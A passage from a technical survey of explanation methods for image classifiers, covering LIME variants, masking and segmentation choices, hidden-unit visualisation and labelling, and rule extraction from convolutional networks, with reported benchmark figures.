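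To fix this, they draw a new visibility rate between 0 and 1 for each copy, so that nearly complete and nearly empty copies are as common as half-hidden ones. This is close to the sampling that Ribeiro and colleagues originally described. They then multiply each copy's weight by a correction factor to undo the over-representation of rare copies. On 150 ImageNet photographs, the new sampling covered a wider range of outputs, and the weighted sum fitted them better on average. Where ordinary sampling already gave a good range of outputs, the two versions produced similar maps.

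The correction restores each kind of copy to its original share, so both versions approach the same limit as the number of copies grows. With 1,000 copies, the new sampling should get closer to that limit when most half-hidden copies score near zero, but the limit still concerns half-hidden photographs. Rashid and colleagues leave a more local version for future work. They also measure success mainly by how uneven the coefficients are, and an uneven map is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

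*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) summarises several other variants that aim at stability. SLIME uses a statistical test to decide how many copies a stable explanation needs, and BayLIME adds prior knowledge about which regions matter. GLIME, from 2024, changes the sampling so that copies stay closer to the original, which also improves fidelity. SLICE, from the same year, drops superpixels whose apparent influence is spurious and adapts how it alters the rest. Stability is desirable but is a weak test by itself, because a method that returned the same map for every photograph would pass.

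### How the segmentation changes the map

The shape-detector result implies that moving a boundary between superpixels can halve a coefficient. Telnoff and colleagues measured the effect of segmentation on real predictions. They compared quickshift with SLIC, another standard algorithm that produces more compact superpixels, and with regions designed for documents, such as the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text.

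They measured agreement between runs and how much of the variation in the network's output the weighted sum explains ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit). They also ran two tests of whether the highlighted regions affect the network's output. The insertion test adds regions one by one, from most to least important, and the class score should rise early if the ranking is good. The deletion test removes regions in the same order, and the score should fall early.

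| Regions | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

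Text boxes do best on every measure except agreement between runs, where a plain grid of 16 rectangles beats them. The grid doesn't depend on the document's content, so much of the gain in agreement must come from having fewer regions. The combined segmentations support this, since agreement falls steadily as the grid becomes finer. But text boxes clearly beat the plain grid on both insertion and deletion, which the number of regions can't easily explain.

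The choice also affected what a user could discover. The document classifier partly relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a known flaw of this dataset. Text boxes made this reliance visible, whereas superpixels often obscured it. Even for the best fit in the table, with an $R^2$ of 0.557, the weighted sum leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained.

For photographs, Knab and colleagues developed DSEG-LIME, which replaces quickshift with Segment Anything, a large model that outlines the objects in almost any picture. DSEG-LIME discards segments smaller than 500 pixels, arranges overlapping ones in a tree (for example, a car with its doors and windscreen below it) and assigns leftover areas to the nearest segment. It runs LIME on the large segments first, and the user can then have it split the most important ones into their parts and run LIME again. Knab and colleagues report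 that DSEG-LIME does better than conventional segmentation on several measures and that its explanations match people's idea of the objects more closely.

That match needs some caution, as Knab and colleagues themselves warn that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works. If the software outlines a whole dog, LIME can only score the dog as a whole. A network that relied only on the texture of the ears would then produce the same map as one that used the entire animal, unless the user asked for a finer split.

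### Why the replacement colour matters

A superpixel scores high only if hiding it changes the output, and whether it does depends on what replaces it. Chaves looked for photographs on which default LIME fails because the replacement is too similar to the original. One shows a black tarantula that fits inside a single superpixel. Filling that superpixel with its average colour, which is also black, leaves a black blob in the shape of a spider. InceptionV3 still had "tarantula" among its five most likely classes, and LIME left the superpixel off the map. When Chaves used the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels instead, the spider almost disappeared and the top five no longer included any spider class.

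Chaves found 12 such failures, partly by looking through 5,500 ImageNet photographs and partly by an automatic search for photographs that resemble their own replacement. A colour chosen by hand to match the background solved 11 of them. The average colour of the neighbours and the median colour along the image's border each solved 10, and the average colour of the whole photograph solved 9. These counts aren't a general ranking, because Chaves selected photographs on which mean-colour replacement failed, and the other colours presumably have failures of their own. Lindl and colleagues later tried eight automatic choices of colour on the most stubborn case, a sticking plaster, but none put the plaster at the top, because a plaster-shaped patch still looks like a plaster in any colour.

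Filling the hidden parts with a strong colour causes the opposite problem, because it adds something to the picture. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, hid more and more of each ImageNet photograph and recorded how often ResNet-50 still gave the right class. Its average accuracy over the whole process was 18% when they blacked out small squares in random order, and 34% when they blacked out the most informative squares first. The random order did more harm, even though it left important parts visible for longer, because scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword puzzle, which are both ImageNet classes, while the most informative squares tend to lie together. Black squares also made ResNet-50 mistake particular species for darker relatives, such as a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

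Their alternative, layer masking, avoids filling the hidden area with a colour. Before each convolutional layer, it extends the visible values slightly into the hidden area by averaging neighbours, so the filters have no sharp edge to respond to. It then keeps only the cells that depend on some visible input. At the end, the network averages each channel over the visible part alone. With this method, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70% with up to half of the squares hidden at random.

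Balasubramanian and Feizi then ran LIME with each kind of masking on 512 photographs. They removed the 20 superpixels that LIME ranked highest and measured the network's remaining accuracy, which should be low if LIME found what the network uses. They also computed an alignment score, which is higher when the map more closely matches a hand-drawn outline of the object.

| Masking | Average accuracy as random squares disappear | Accuracy without LIME's top 20 (quickshift) | Accuracy without LIME's top 20 (squares) | Alignment with the object (quickshift) | Alignment with the object (squares) |
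|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.570 | 0.701 | 0.138 | 0.020 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.348 | 0.609 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.229 | 0.334 | 0.324 | 0.250 |

The removal test is more convincing than the test of alignment with the object. It removed superpixels by turning them grey, which if anything should favour the maps made with grey, yet layer masking still did clearly better. The alignment test assumes that the network should be using the object, so an accurate map of a network that relies on the background would score badly. The comparison also leaves out LIME's default mean-colour replacement, which introduces less foreign colour than black or grey and might have done better.

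Layer masking requires access to every layer of the network, so LIME with layer masking is no longer a black-box method and loses its main practical advantage over explanations of hidden units. With vision transformers, a researcher can apply the same idea more simply by leaving out the vectors for the masked patches.

Another approach still treats the classifier as a black box but replaces the hidden regions with realistic content. Lindl and colleagues did this with LaMa, a network that fills holes in photographs plausibly, and called the result LILI. At first, LaMa reconstructed the rose hips it was supposed to remove, because superpixel boundaries often leave a thin rim of the object visible. Widening the hidden area by a few pixels solved this, and the sticking plaster then ranked first in the map.

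On a standard measure of how far a set of images differs from real photographs, LILI's copies scored 6.7 and default LIME's scored 30.5 (lower is better). LIME-G, an earlier variant with an older hole-filling network, scored 56.5, worse than default LIME's plain colour. The explanations improved less. Lindl and colleagues cropped each photograph to the region the map marked as important and checked whether a small crop was enough for InceptionV3 to recognise the class. LILI averaged −1.82 on the resulting score and default LIME averaged −1.63 (lower is again better). The gap is modest, since the scores for the middle half of the photographs spanned about 1.1 under either method.

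LILI was also slower, at about 12 seconds per photograph, and slightly less stable, with runs agreeing at 0.852 against 0.889. Lindl and colleagues suspect it is less stable because the content of a hidden superpixel now depends on which others are hidden with it. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise a more basic objection to hole-filling. If the mask covers a dog's snout, the most plausible fill is another snout. The network's output would then barely change, and LIME would score the snout near zero for the same reason that it missed the tarantula.

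These failures are accidental, but Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can also deliberately build a classifier that misleads LIME.

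## How is a single hidden unit shown in pictures or described in words?

Unlike LIME, every technique for explaining a hidden unit requires access to the unit's activation, and some also require the network's weights. Most begin by finding or making pictures that strongly activate the unit. The researcher can then show people these pictures or try to describe what they have in common.

### Top photographs and gradients

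The simplest technique is to run the network on a large set of photographs, record the unit's activation on each, and look at the photographs with the highest values. A channel has a grid of activations for each photograph, so the researcher first reduces the grid to its mean or maximum. Ranking by the mean tends to select photographs filled with the pattern, while ranking by the maximum tends to select those with a single strong match. The researcher can also use the grid to crop each photograph to the area of highest activation.

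The photographs that activate a unit most are easy to understand, but they contain more than the unit responds to. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of dogs' eyes, which usually appear with dogs' faces, so a row of dog photographs can't show which of the two activates the unit.

For a single photograph, the gradient narrows this down. If $h_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ on photograph $x$, the gradient gives each pixel value $x_m$ the score

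$$g_m = \frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_m},$$

which is the rate at which the activation rises as that value rises and all the others stay the same. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients during training, finds all 150,000 scores in one pass from the unit back to the pixels. The resulting map is often noisy, and it describes only the effect of very small changes.

Guided backpropagation, a variant from 2014, gives cleaner maps. At each layer where the network sets negative values to zero on the forward pass, this method also sets negative gradients to zero on the backward pass. Suppose a unit computes $h = \max(0,\,2a-b)$ from two units in the layer below, $a=\max(0,x_1)$ and $b=\max(0,x_2)$, where the pixel values are $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$. The activation is 5, and the ordinary gradient is 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Guided backpropagation replaces the −1 with 0, so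 the second pixel disappears from the map even though raising its value lowers the activation.

The cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that many methods for mapping important pixels have failed simple sanity checks. In one check, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the later layers' weights were randomized, so the maps can't have shown much about what those layers had learned.

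### Building a picture by gradient ascent

Feature visualisation uses the same gradient to make a new picture. It starts from random noise, computes how each pixel value affects the unit's activation, changes all the values slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. For a channel with $n$ cells, the usual objective is the mean activation minus a penalty:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\ \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}A_k(i,j)(x)\;-\;\lambda R(x)\Big).$$

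Each step adds a small multiple of this expression's gradient to the picture. The penalty $R$, called a regulariser, is needed because plain gradient ascent tends to produce a fine, noisy pattern that activates the unit strongly but that people can't interpret. *Feature Visualization* describes three kinds of remedy. A frequency penalty discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step, so only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. A learned prior restricts the search to pictures that resemble real photographs, for example by optimising the input of an image generator instead of the pixels.

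Gradient ascent adds only what raises the activation, so in principle a unit that responds only to dogs' eyes should yield eyes without faces. But the regularisers also shape the result, and people chose them partly because they made the pictures look better. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) adds that these pictures show only extremes. A feature that brings a unit to 70% of its maximum may never appear in them.

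### Can people predict a unit from its pictures?

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen the picture should be able to predict how the unit responds to new images. Borowski and colleagues tested this with channels of InceptionV1, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Participants saw reference pictures that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either synthetic images from feature visualisation or real photographs.

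Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that looked especially interpretable gave only slightly higher scores than randomly chosen ones. The task was easy by design, since the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range.

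Photographs may have had an advantage here because the test images were also photographs, and a matching background or breed of dog would help participants even if the channel ignored it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore designed a test in which knowing what caused the activation should matter. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels replaced by its average colour. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. This task is close to predicting how LIME's masking would affect a hidden unit.

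| Reference pictures | Correct choice between two photographs | Correct choice between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

The synthetic images no longer performed worse, but they did not perform better either. A strategy of always choosing the copy whose main object is less covered, which requires no reference pictures, scored 63%. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores. A large square can't isolate a small feature, which limits the test, and some channels were much easier than others.

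Individual units don't seem to be easier for people to interpret in newer networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared networks that differed in size, training data, architecture and training method, and found that none of these differences helped.

### What the most activating picture leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues gave reasons independent of human judgement to doubt feature visualisation. They first showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations show unrelated images while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. This matters mainly to an outside auditor who receives a network from a developer with something to hide.

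They then checked an unmodified InceptionV1. If a synthetic picture for the class "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the two sets of activations, rescaled so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The result was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. They used output units because the correct meaning of those units is known, so the check is indirect evidence about hidden units.

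Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that a function's maximum does little to determine its other values. Suppose a unit responds to redness, with activation 0 for a picture with no red and 1 for a completely red one. The activation might stay near 0 until the picture is almost entirely red, or rise to nearly 1 with only a little red. The least and most activating pictures are the same in both cases. Someone who has seen only those two pictures can do no better than guess 0.5 for a half-red one, and that guess may be wrong by almost 0.5 in either direction.

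Geirhos and colleagues proved that even with perfect knowledge of both extremes of a unit's response, no method of predicting the rest can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than guessing the midpoint. This is true even if the function is known to be a neural network, steadily increasing or convex. The extremes are enough if the function is constant or a straight line in one variable, but no useful hidden unit is that simple. Visualisations could still be informative for the networks people actually train, and the 82% in the first human study suggests that they are, at least for extreme activations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always together with real photographs.

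### Matching a unit to labelled regions

Viewers have to interpret pictures themselves. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated that step by treating each channel as if it were meant to outline one concept. They combined several datasets into one, called Broden, which has pixel-level labels for objects, parts, materials and colours, and whole-image labels for scenes and textures.

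The method runs the network on all of Broden and finds the threshold that a channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges each activation grid to the size of the photograph and marks the pixels above the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is the set of marked pixels in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the set that people labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

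The channel takes the label of the highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04. The table gives a worked example with a dataset of six pixels. The ones and zeros for the unit and the single concepts come from *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), and the concept names are only for illustration.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | IoU with the unit |
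|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit above threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Green | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Striped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Green AND grass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| (Striped AND NOT green) OR grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The unit and "grass" share pixels 1 and 2, and together they cover pixels 1 to 4, so the score is 2/4, the highest for any single concept.

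Real scores are far lower, partly because of the threshold. If a channel's marked pixels make up 0.5% of all pixels and lie entirely within the sky, which covers 20%, the score is only 0.5/20 = 0.025. That is below the 0.04 cut-off, even though the channel responds only to sky. The score is therefore biased towards concepts that cover small areas, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong.

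Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise scenes, then asked people whether each unit's label described the image patches that activated it most. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units whose meaning people had already agreed on.

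Network Dissection also tested whether single units are the right thing to label. It applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, which replaced each of the 256 channels with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, since the rest of the network can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%. Individual channels therefore match human concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures do.

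### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

A single word may be too narrow or too broad to describe a unit. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the overlap score but searches for logical formulas. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with another concept using AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats up to a chosen length.

They applied this to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) trained on scenes. The average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Part of the rise is automatic, because a longer formula is accepted only if it scores higher, but some changes are informative. For one channel, the best single label was "bullring", which scored 0.05. Its ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and listed baseball fields, tennis courts,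 volleyball courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

A person still has to interpret the formulas. One channel's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense once someone notices that all three have vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks. Mu and Andreas judged that 69% of a sample of 128 channels had a meaningful combination of concepts and that the rest were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things.

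A search that keeps only the best candidates at each step can also miss the best formula. In the six-pixel example, a search that kept two formulas at each length would retain "green AND grass" (0.67) and "green OR striped" (0.60). It would miss the formula that scores 0.75 because that formula begins with "striped AND NOT green", which scores only 0.33. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the highest-scoring formula under the same restrictions. Using it, they found that 10% to 40% of the earlier formulas were not the best available when concepts overlapped.

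Another way to use labelled images is to compare photographs that activate a unit with photographs that don't. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, link the objects in each photograph to a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia categories. A reasoning program then searches for a category that covers as many of the activating photographs and as few of the others as possible. The categories provide a much larger vocabulary than Broden's, and the search follows explicit logical steps.

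Even a label that fits the images that activate a unit most strongly can be a poor guide to what a new image contains. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, found that a unit labelled "central reservation" (the strip between two carriageways) was active on 96% of web images of central reservations, but also on 85% of images without one. Counting only activations above 40% of the unit's maximum reduced the 85% figure to 20%.

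They treat such percentages as the chance that a detection is wrong, but that chance also depends on how common the concept is. Their "buffet" unit exceeds 20% of its maximum activation on 12% of images without a buffet. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet, the unit would respond to about 120 of the others. Even if it also responded to all ten buffets, more than nine in ten of its responses would be wrong. Using several units together helps. Four units related to skyscrapers were all active on 81% of skyscraper images and only 13% of others.

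### Descriptions from vision-language models

Outlining regions by hand is slow, and Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, note that the methods based on overlap are suited mainly to convolutional units. More recent methods use models such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to turn pictures and phrases into vectors that lie close together when they match. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, score a phrase $t$ for a group of $n$ highly activating image crops by the average similarity

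$$g(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\cos\big(E_I(x_p),\,E_T(t)\big),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The phrases with the highest scores become the unit's labels. This follows CLIP-Dissect, a method from 2023 that compares a unit's activations with a list of candidate words and needs no labelled regions.

Other methods write descriptions instead of choosing them from a list. MILAN uses a captioning network trained on descriptions that people wrote for groups of image regions. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) has one model caption the top-activating crops and a language model summarise the captions. Free descriptions can name things that a list leaves out, but they can be too specific or too vague. For example, DnD labelled one unit "various perched creatures".

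### How much of a unit's effect do the top images explain?

MILAN bases a unit's description on 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect, in its usual form, on 100. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's effect on the network's performance comes from such images. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's loss and accuracy changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They then added up the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction, and calculated how much of the total came from the photographs that activated the channel most.

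| Most activating photographs | Number | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last stage | Share of effect, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 0.2% of photographs have 7.6 times as much effect as the same number of average photographs, so they are a reasonable place to begin. But more than 98% of the channel's effect comes from photographs that were not used to produce the label. Network Dissection has a similar problem because, although it uses every image, it discards all activations outside the top 0.5% of positions.

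Some units respond to different things at different activation levels, so a label drawn from their top images can be incomplete. Channel 136 in ResNet-50's last stage is most active on snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. A label drawn from its top images would be "snow", which leaves out the dogs. The ablation figures show that accurate labels for the top images can leave most of a channel's effect unexplained, but they don't show how many channels respond to different things at different levels.

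Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its full range of activations. A regression with a penalty on large weights first narrows thousands of concepts to a few candidates. A search then adds candidates one at a time, up to ten, and stops early if another would improve the fit too little. For channel 136, the largest terms are 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled, and the sum also includes dogs.

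On new photographs, the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations of ResNet-50's last-stage channels, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. This is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a channel's activation.

### Labels that researchers test before accepting them

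Two methods from 2026 test a proposed label by generating pictures of it and checking whether they activate the unit. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does this to search for labels beyond a fixed vocabulary. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model proposes a new phrase based on the scores so far, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The phrase's score is the unit's mean activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one last general phrase, and LINE returns whichever phrase scored highest. For one unit, it moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the final labels were not in the initial vocabulary.

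On the *CoSy* benchmark, which compares a unit's activations on generated pictures of its label with those on control images, LINE scored 0.95 on average and CLIP-Dissect 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LINE has an advantage because it uses the same image generator as the benchmark. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its score fell but remained above its competitors'. They also measured how well labels predict the full range of a unit's activations on real photographs. LINE again came first overall, but its average correlation was only 0.05, against 0.04 for DnD and 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE searches for the phrase that activates a unit most, so it is not surprising that its labels predict ordinary activations poorly.

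Ji and colleagues use generated pictures to reject labels. Their method first sets aside units whose high activations don't stand out clearly from their typical ones, since such units may have no definite meaning. It then takes each remaining unit's top 20 images, crops them and sorts the crops into groups, so that one unit can have several labels. Finally, it generates pictures of each proposed label and counts how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. For one unit, 98% of the pictures of "curly dense coat" did, so that label passed, but only 26% of the pictures of "small round beards" did.

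The new method's average success rate on ResNet-50 was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. This comparison favors the new method, which discards labels with below-average success rates before calculating the final average. Without that last step, its rate was 73%, and some of the remaining lead may come from setting aside difficult units. The filter is still useful to someone who would rather have no label than a wrong one. However, it counts only activations in a unit's top 1%, so it could accept "snow" as the label for channel 136 without any sign of the dogs.

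## How are rules extracted from hidden units?

A label describes one hidden unit, but a classifier's decision depends on many units together. Rule extraction expresses that dependence in statements such as "if this channel is active and that one is not, the class is street". Researchers can run a set of these rules on new photographs and measure how often it returns the same class as the network, which is called the rules' fidelity. The rules' accuracy is how often they return the correct class. A network and its rules could each be right on 80% of photographs and still disagree on up to 40% of them, if they made their mistakes on different photographs.

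### Rules from outside the network and rules from its parts

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since at least the 1990s, and *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) uses a distinction from that period. A *pedagogical* method treats the network as a black box and finds rules that relate its outputs to its inputs. A *decompositional* method writes separate rules for parts of the network, such as individual neurons, which together account for the whole. An *eclectic* method combines the two.

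LIME is a black-box method, so it belongs with the pedagogical ones. *What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) classes it as model distillation, which means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. But a pedagogical rule set usually covers the whole network, while LIME explains a single photograph, and LIME produces a weighted sum rather than a rule. The decision trees that Shi and colleagues use in place of the sum are closer to rules.

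The term "decompositional" has more than one meaning. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) reserves it for methods that generate rules from the network's parameters. Townsend and colleagues' method records which channels are active and fits rules to those records without using the network's weights, so it could equally be called a pedagogical method that works on one layer at a time. A method that uses only activations may put the wrong channel in a rule if two channels are nearly always active together and the network uses only one of them.

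### ERIC step by step

ERIC, short for Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions, works on a convolutional network that has already finished training. It first reduces every channel to on or off. For photograph $x$, it adds up the absolute values in channel $k$'s activation grid, which gives the grid's L1 norm, and compares the total with the channel's average over the $n$ training photographs:

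$$b_k(x)=\begin{cases}\text{on} & \text{if } \lVert A_k(x)\rVert_1>\theta_k\\ \text{off} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \theta_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert A_k(x_i)\rVert_1 .$$

In a network that sets negative values to zero, this means that a channel is on when its mean activation is higher than usual. The on/off value doesn't record the pattern's position or strength, so a channel barely above its average counts the same as one at ten times its average.

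ERIC then fits a decision tree that uses the on/off values to predict the network's own output rather than the correct label. At each step, the tree splits the photographs by the channel that best separates the classes, as measured by Gini impurity, $1-\sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in a group. For example, a group of 50 streets and 50 forest roads has an impurity of 0.5. If one channel is on for 38 of the streets and 2 of the forest roads, the "on" group has an impurity of 0.095 and the "off" group 0.32, for a weighted average of 0.23. The tree splits on this channel if no other channel gives a lower average.

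Each path from the top of the tree to an end point becomes a rule. The rule's conclusion is the most common class among the photographs that reach that point. ERIC merges rules where it can. For example, "A and B, therefore C" and "A and not B, therefore C" become "A, therefore C". The same procedure can produce rules that describe the channels of one layer in terms of the channels in the layer below.

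In the last step, a person names the channels that appear in the rules by looking at the ten training photographs that activate each channel most. The rules work equally well without names. To classify a new photograph, the network runs up to the chosen layer, and the rules replace everything after it.

### A test on road scenes

Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, on photographs of three kinds of road scene at a time, chosen from five kinds, which gives ten combinations. For extracting rules, the best settings were the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels, and a tree depth of five. The table gives five of the ten results, with size measured as the total number of conditions across all rules.

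| Classes | Network's test accuracy | Rules' test accuracy | Rules | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 127 |
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 196 |
| Desert road, driveway, forest road | 90.2% | 81.6% | 31 | 171 |
| Forest road, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 34 | 185 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 181 |

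In the best case, 25 short rules replace all the layers after the last convolutional one and lose 4.4 percentage points of accuracy. In the worst case, the rules lose 21.3 points, so they must classify at least a fifth of the test photographs differently from the network. This weaker rule set is also the larger one, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain its poor result. The on/off values probably discard information the network uses to distinguish driveways from streets and forest roads.

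The almost perfect result in the second row measures accuracy, not fidelity. On the training photographs for the same three classes, the network was right 95.0% of the time and the rules 85.0%, so they disagreed on at least one photograph in ten.

Deeper trees gave higher fidelity and longer programs. Rules from later layers generally did better than rules from earlier ones, as one would expect, since they replace less of the network. When Townsend and colleagues chained rules through several layers, from the thirteenth back to the eighth, accuracy fell with each added layer and program size grew exponentially.

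### "Crowd and not grass, therefore street"

With the channels named, one of the rules for the first row of the table is

$$\text{Crowd}\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Grass}\ \rightarrow\ \text{street}.$$

This rule is enough for the network because it only has to distinguish desert roads, forest roads and streets. People rarely appear in photographs of the first two, so a crowd without grass indicates a street. The rule is a poor description of the world in general, since crowds also gather in stadiums and on beaches, and many streets have grass verges. Adding a fourth class, such as beaches, could make it fail.

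The channel names make the rule look more general than it is. The photographs that most activate the "grass" channel are mainly of desert roads with patches of grass, so "not grass" may be closer to "not desert with patches of grass". Another channel's top photographs had so little in common that Townsend and colleagues named the channel "TreesMisc".

The same rules account for some of the network's mistakes. A second rule assigns a photograph to "desert road" if the grass channel is on and three tree channels are off. Both the rules and the network gave this label to a forest road with grass beside it and only a few trees. They also made the same mistakes on two other photographs. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared successes, because two unrelated methods can easily agree on the right answer. Still, three selected photographs are a small sample, and the network could have made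 the same mistakes for different reasons.

### Conditions with "not", and rules with exceptions

Some earlier methods that drew graphs of a network's parts could express only that a part was present. ERIC's rules can also require a channel to be off, which is useful when a class is easiest to recognise by what it lacks.

Negated conditions are easy to misread. "Not grass" means only that the grass channel is no more active than average, so a photograph with a small lawn can satisfy it. The condition also doesn't prove that missing grass raises the street logit. A tree fitted to the winning class could include "not grass" in a rule for streets even if the grass channel has no effect on the street logit and only raises the one for "desert road".

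*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) gives negation a larger role. Its rules have a default conclusion and a list of exceptions, as in "birds fly, unless they are penguins". The learning algorithm first looks for conditions that many photographs of a class meet but few others do. It then learns a second rule that describes the photographs the first rule covers wrongly, and this second rule becomes the exception. One example rule assigns a photograph to "bathroom" if the bathtub channel is on, the bed channel is off and a certain exception doesn't apply.

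NeSyFOLD also differs from ERIC in that its on/off threshold combines each channel's mean with its standard deviation, and it names channels automatically from labelled regions, much as Network Dissection does. A channel may get two names, such as "cabinets" and "door", if both fit about equally well.

### Rules between groups of units

ERIC and NeSyFOLD treat each channel as having its own meaning. Fischer and colleagues instead assume that a network often spreads a concept over several neurons, so their algorithm, ExplaiNN, looks for groups of neurons that encode a concept together. Its rules have the form $X \rightarrow Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are sets of neurons in different layers. A neuron counts as active if its value is above zero.

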